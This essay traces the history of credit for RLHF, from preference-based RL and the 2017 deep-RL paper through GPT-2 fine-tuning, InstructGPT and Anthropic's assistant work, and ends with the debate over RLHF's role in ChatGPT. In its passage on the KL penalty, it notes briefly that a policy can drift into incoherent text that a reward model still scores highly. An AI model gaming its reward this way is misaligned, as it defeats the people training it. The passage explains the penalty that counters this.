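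In his lecture slides *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) lists what the 2017 team gave up in order to use deep RL. APRIL computes the most useful behaviour to show next, which means solving a new control problem before each question. That is impractical when training takes a day. The 2017 system instead chose clips from behaviour the policy had already produced, using disagreement among three reward models as a rough guide. Akrour calls these changes "concessions" and doubts that they give enough variety. He now works on crop management, where the judge might be a single farmer, and considers it unrealistic to expect the 500 or more answers that deep systems need.

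The 2017 team gave up efficient questions and gained much harder tasks. One reason not to call this an invention is that other researchers could have taken the same step. Christiano and colleagues placed their work in a recent trend of scaling up reward learning with deep networks, which other groups had already done for learning from demonstrations. On 28 September 2017, less than four months after the human-preferences paper, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues posted *Deep TAMER*, a version of TAMER for more complex environments. Peter Stone, who had co-written the original, was one of the four authors. They may well have started before the human-preferences paper came out.

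The idea of learning a reward from comparisons and training a policy on it belongs to the earlier researchers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag have the best claim to it among those Christiano and colleagues cite. Christiano and colleagues invented the deep-learning version of this existing method. Nobody had shown that it would work with deep RL. A reward learned from a few hundred comparisons might have been too crude for a deep RL agent, and people might have been too slow or too inconsistent. Many inventions consist of getting known parts to work together where they had not worked before, and the 2017 system qualifies by that standard.

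### Where specialists draw the line

Specialists tell this history differently depending on what they think RLHF covers. Akrour treats preference-based RL and RLHF as the same thing. In his slides, he puts his own 2014 paper and the 2017 paper in one category, systems that turn preferences into rewards and then apply RL, and describes the 2017 system as one of the first versions to use deep learning. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the 2017 authors' description of their debts to earlier work supports it.

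The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) dates the beginning of RLHF later, calling the 2017 paper the "primary reference" and the work "introducing RLHF". Its history of the years up to 2018, headed "RL on Preferences", presents TAMER as one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF. TAMER is a little odd as the early example, since Christiano and colleagues considered Akrour's algorithm more similar to their own.

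The two accounts agree on who did what and when, but differ on whether the work before 2017 was RLHF under another name or only a precursor to it. Akrour adds that people now mostly use the name RLHF for training language models, and neither his systems nor the 2017 system trained those.

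## The case for those who brought the method to language models

OpenAI took more than five years to get from simulated robots and Atari games to ChatGPT, and most of the people who did that work were not among the 2017 paper's six authors.

### From Atari to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to move to language right away. In his 2023 account, he says he hoped to have a version with language models by the first half of 2018, a schedule he now considers about two and a half times too optimistic. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later introduced the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype. The prototype used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, and didn't look promising enough to scale up.

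Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. Christiano recalls that they both thought language was the most important area for this research, but that Irving had more conviction. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. Fine-tuning means training a model further after it has learned from a large amount of text. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time.

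In the team's first paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles and Reddit posts. People saw four candidate texts and picked the best. For style, people preferred a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 86% of the time. The summarisation models, trained on 60,000 choices, mostly copied whole sentences from the source. People liked their summaries better than human-written ones, but no better than the article's first three sentences. The team suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

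The 2017 agents had started from random behaviour, but GPT-2 could already write fluent English, so the feedback only had to steer it. The reward model also started from GPT-2, because scoring the text required understanding it.

Starting from a capable model creates a new problem, since RL can ruin what the model already knows. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

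$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the policy now gives to that answer, ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer scores 2 but has become 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.1 × 6.9 (the natural log of 1,000), or 0.69, which leaves 1.31. An answer that scores 1.5 and is as likely as before has no penalty, so its final score is higher. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into incoherent text that the reward model scores highly.

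Ziegler and colleagues credited this penalty to earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. They also acknowledged that Böhm and colleagues had in the same year trained a summariser with RL on a reward learned from human ratings, so even the move to language models had more than one origin.

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concentrated on Reddit posts and on getting better human judgments. They trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work, until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The team collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback 61% of the time over those written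 by the original posters. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about five points.

Christiano thought the method now looked ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe ended up leading that effort as a separate team. Others worked on harder summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise sections of a novel and then summarise the summaries. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over his team.

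Lowe's effort led to InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summarising to whatever customers asked GPT-3 to do. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the imitation stage, which used about 13,000 training prompts. They also ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, so this produced at least 198,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

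The main novelty of InstructGPT was its breadth. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method followed the 2019 and 2020 papers, and called their work "a direct application of RLHF". ChatGPT came out eight months later. In the announcement, which Nathan Lambert quotes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF "using the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in data collection.

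Anthropic was working on the same problem. In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues studied how well models learn to predict human preferences, as groundwork for RL (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained a full assistant (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Crowdworkers chatted with the models and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

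Bai and colleagues added attention to harm and a roughly weekly cycle in which they retrained the models on fresh feedback and returned them to the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for real-world tasks.

### Amodei's place in the author lists

| Paper | Number of authors | Also wrote the 2017 paper | Amodei's position |
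| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 8 | Brown, Amodei, Christiano | Sixth |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 9 | Amodei, Christiano | Eighth |
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | 7 | Leike, Christiano | Not an author |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | 22 | Amodei, Brown | 17th |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 20 | Christiano, Leike | Not an author |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 31 | Amodei, Brown | 25th |

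Amodei is an author of four of the six papers, so he didn't lose interest in the method after 2017. InstructGPT, the one closest to ChatGPT, is not among the four. He had left OpenAI more than a year before it appeared. (A footnote in it says that "DA" won a contest to write the best prompt for GPT-3, but those are presumably the initials of Diogo Almeida, the fourth author.)

It is harder to tell how much Amodei did on the papers he did sign. Seven of the 2020 paper's nine authors have an asterisk marking them as members of the team whose project it was, and Amodei and Radford do not. Christiano's account of the years after the 2017 paper names Radford, Irving, Lowe and Leike but not Amodei, so it gives him no specific contribution like his 2017 advice to use real people. The omission proves little, because the account is a short list of Christiano's own involvement. Amodei most likely supported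 the language work as a senior colleague while others designed and ran it.

If "RLHF" means the method behind chatbots, Irving has a better claim than Amodei to have started it, and Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and Lowe have better claims to have made it work. Few biographies or headlines mention any of them, partly because of the name "RLHF".

### How the name moved the credit

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that Christiano and his co-authors used the older term "preference-based RL" in 2017, and that other researchers coined "RLHF" later. The earliest source they give for "RLHF" is the Anthropic paper of December 2021.

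OpenAI's papers fit that date. Ziegler and colleagues wrote of "reward learning" in 2019, and Wu and colleagues were still writing "reinforcement learning (RL) from human preferences" in September 2021. The InstructGPT paper used the abbreviation "RLHF" in March 2022, and Anthropic put the full phrase in a title a month later. Nobody has shown who coined the term. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, is an author of both of the 2022 papers, so people at the two companies may have been saying "RLHF" for some time before either published it.

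Askell and colleagues cited only the 2017 paper for RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues cited the 2017 and 2020 papers together. Both choices were reasonable, since the labs' own work had started with the 2017 paper. But after ChatGPT, "RLHF" came to mean the whole process of training a chatbot, while the citation stayed the same. A reader who followed it would find six names, including Amodei's, and might assume those six people had designed all of it.

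*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) says that Christiano and colleagues established the RLHF framework by combining a reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm used for InstructGPT. IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* credits the 2017 paper with introducing PPO. Both are wrong, because John Schulman and colleagues published PPO separately, a month after the human-preferences paper, and Christiano and colleagues had trained their agents with older algorithms.

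Later work sometimes gets too much credit. *InstructionCP* (2024) says that Ouyang and colleagues "formally outlined the RLHF algorithm", with its three stages of imitating good answers, training a reward model and running PPO, but Stiennon and colleagues had used all three stages in 2020. Lambert is more careful, crediting the 2019 paper with formalising many of the field's standard terms and InstructGPT with establishing the standard recipe.

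### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

People care who invented RLHF mainly because of ChatGPT, but Christiano doubts that RLHF was decisive for ChatGPT. In his 2023 essay he argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

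Christiano answered that GPT-3 had already improved a lot before ChatGPT, but that the public hadn't noticed until OpenAI offered a free chatbot that anyone could use. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

The closest thing to a direct test was a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022: text-davinci-003, which was trained with RL on a reward model, and text-davinci-002, which was not. Christiano said the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. Other commenters noted that the models might also have differed in their underlying training data. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, by imitating the outputs that reviewers rated highest, so the comparison tests the value of the RL step but provides little evidence about the value of human feedback.

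Habryka later pointed to the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which he called economically unviable because it behaved so badly. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess. A third commenter blamed poor training data, since earlier models without RLHF had not repeated themselves the way Bing's did.

The published experiments favour Habryka on imitation. Imitation did clearly worse than RLHF in the 2020 summaries, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to a version that had only imitated the contractors' answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which other researchers published in May 2023, gives some support to Christiano's claim that other methods could do the job. DPO trains a language model directly on pairwise comparisons, without the separate reward model and RL used in the 2017 paper, and developers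 of open models soon adopted it widely. But it still needs preference feedback, in the form of those comparisons.

Christiano and Habryka both had a stake in how much RLHF had mattered. Christiano was answering critics, including Habryka, who said that RLHF research had done harm by speeding up AI. In this argument, giving the research credit for ChatGPT also meant blaming it, so Christiano had less to answer for if the research had mattered less.

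If Christiano is right, the 2017 work was still an invention, but its inventors deserve credit for getting there early, not for making chatbots possible. Being a "co-inventor of RLHF" would then mean less than it sounds. Böhm and colleagues' summariser supports his view, because people outside OpenAI were already combining learned rewards with RL on text in 2019.

If Habryka is right, a lot of credit is due, and most of it belongs to the people who made RLHF work on language models, though Amodei would still get a share. Habryka said Anthropic was the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system, and he didn't count it as independent because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. On that view, RLHF depended on a small group of people who knew each other, and Amodei was one of them from the start.

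### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Human feedback is now one part of a longer process. Anthropic had begun replacing some of it by December 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (2022) described training models to be harmless with feedback from an AI, while still relying on people's judgments for helpfulness. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert describes three main kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text: imitating good answers, learning from preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a maths answer is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised verifiable rewards with its R1 model in 2025, and Lambert writes that most of the innovation is now in that area. RLHF remains the main tool for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style. Models like ChatGPT and Claude now go through many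 rounds of training, and outsiders can't tell how much of the feedback still comes from people because the developers haven't published the full details.
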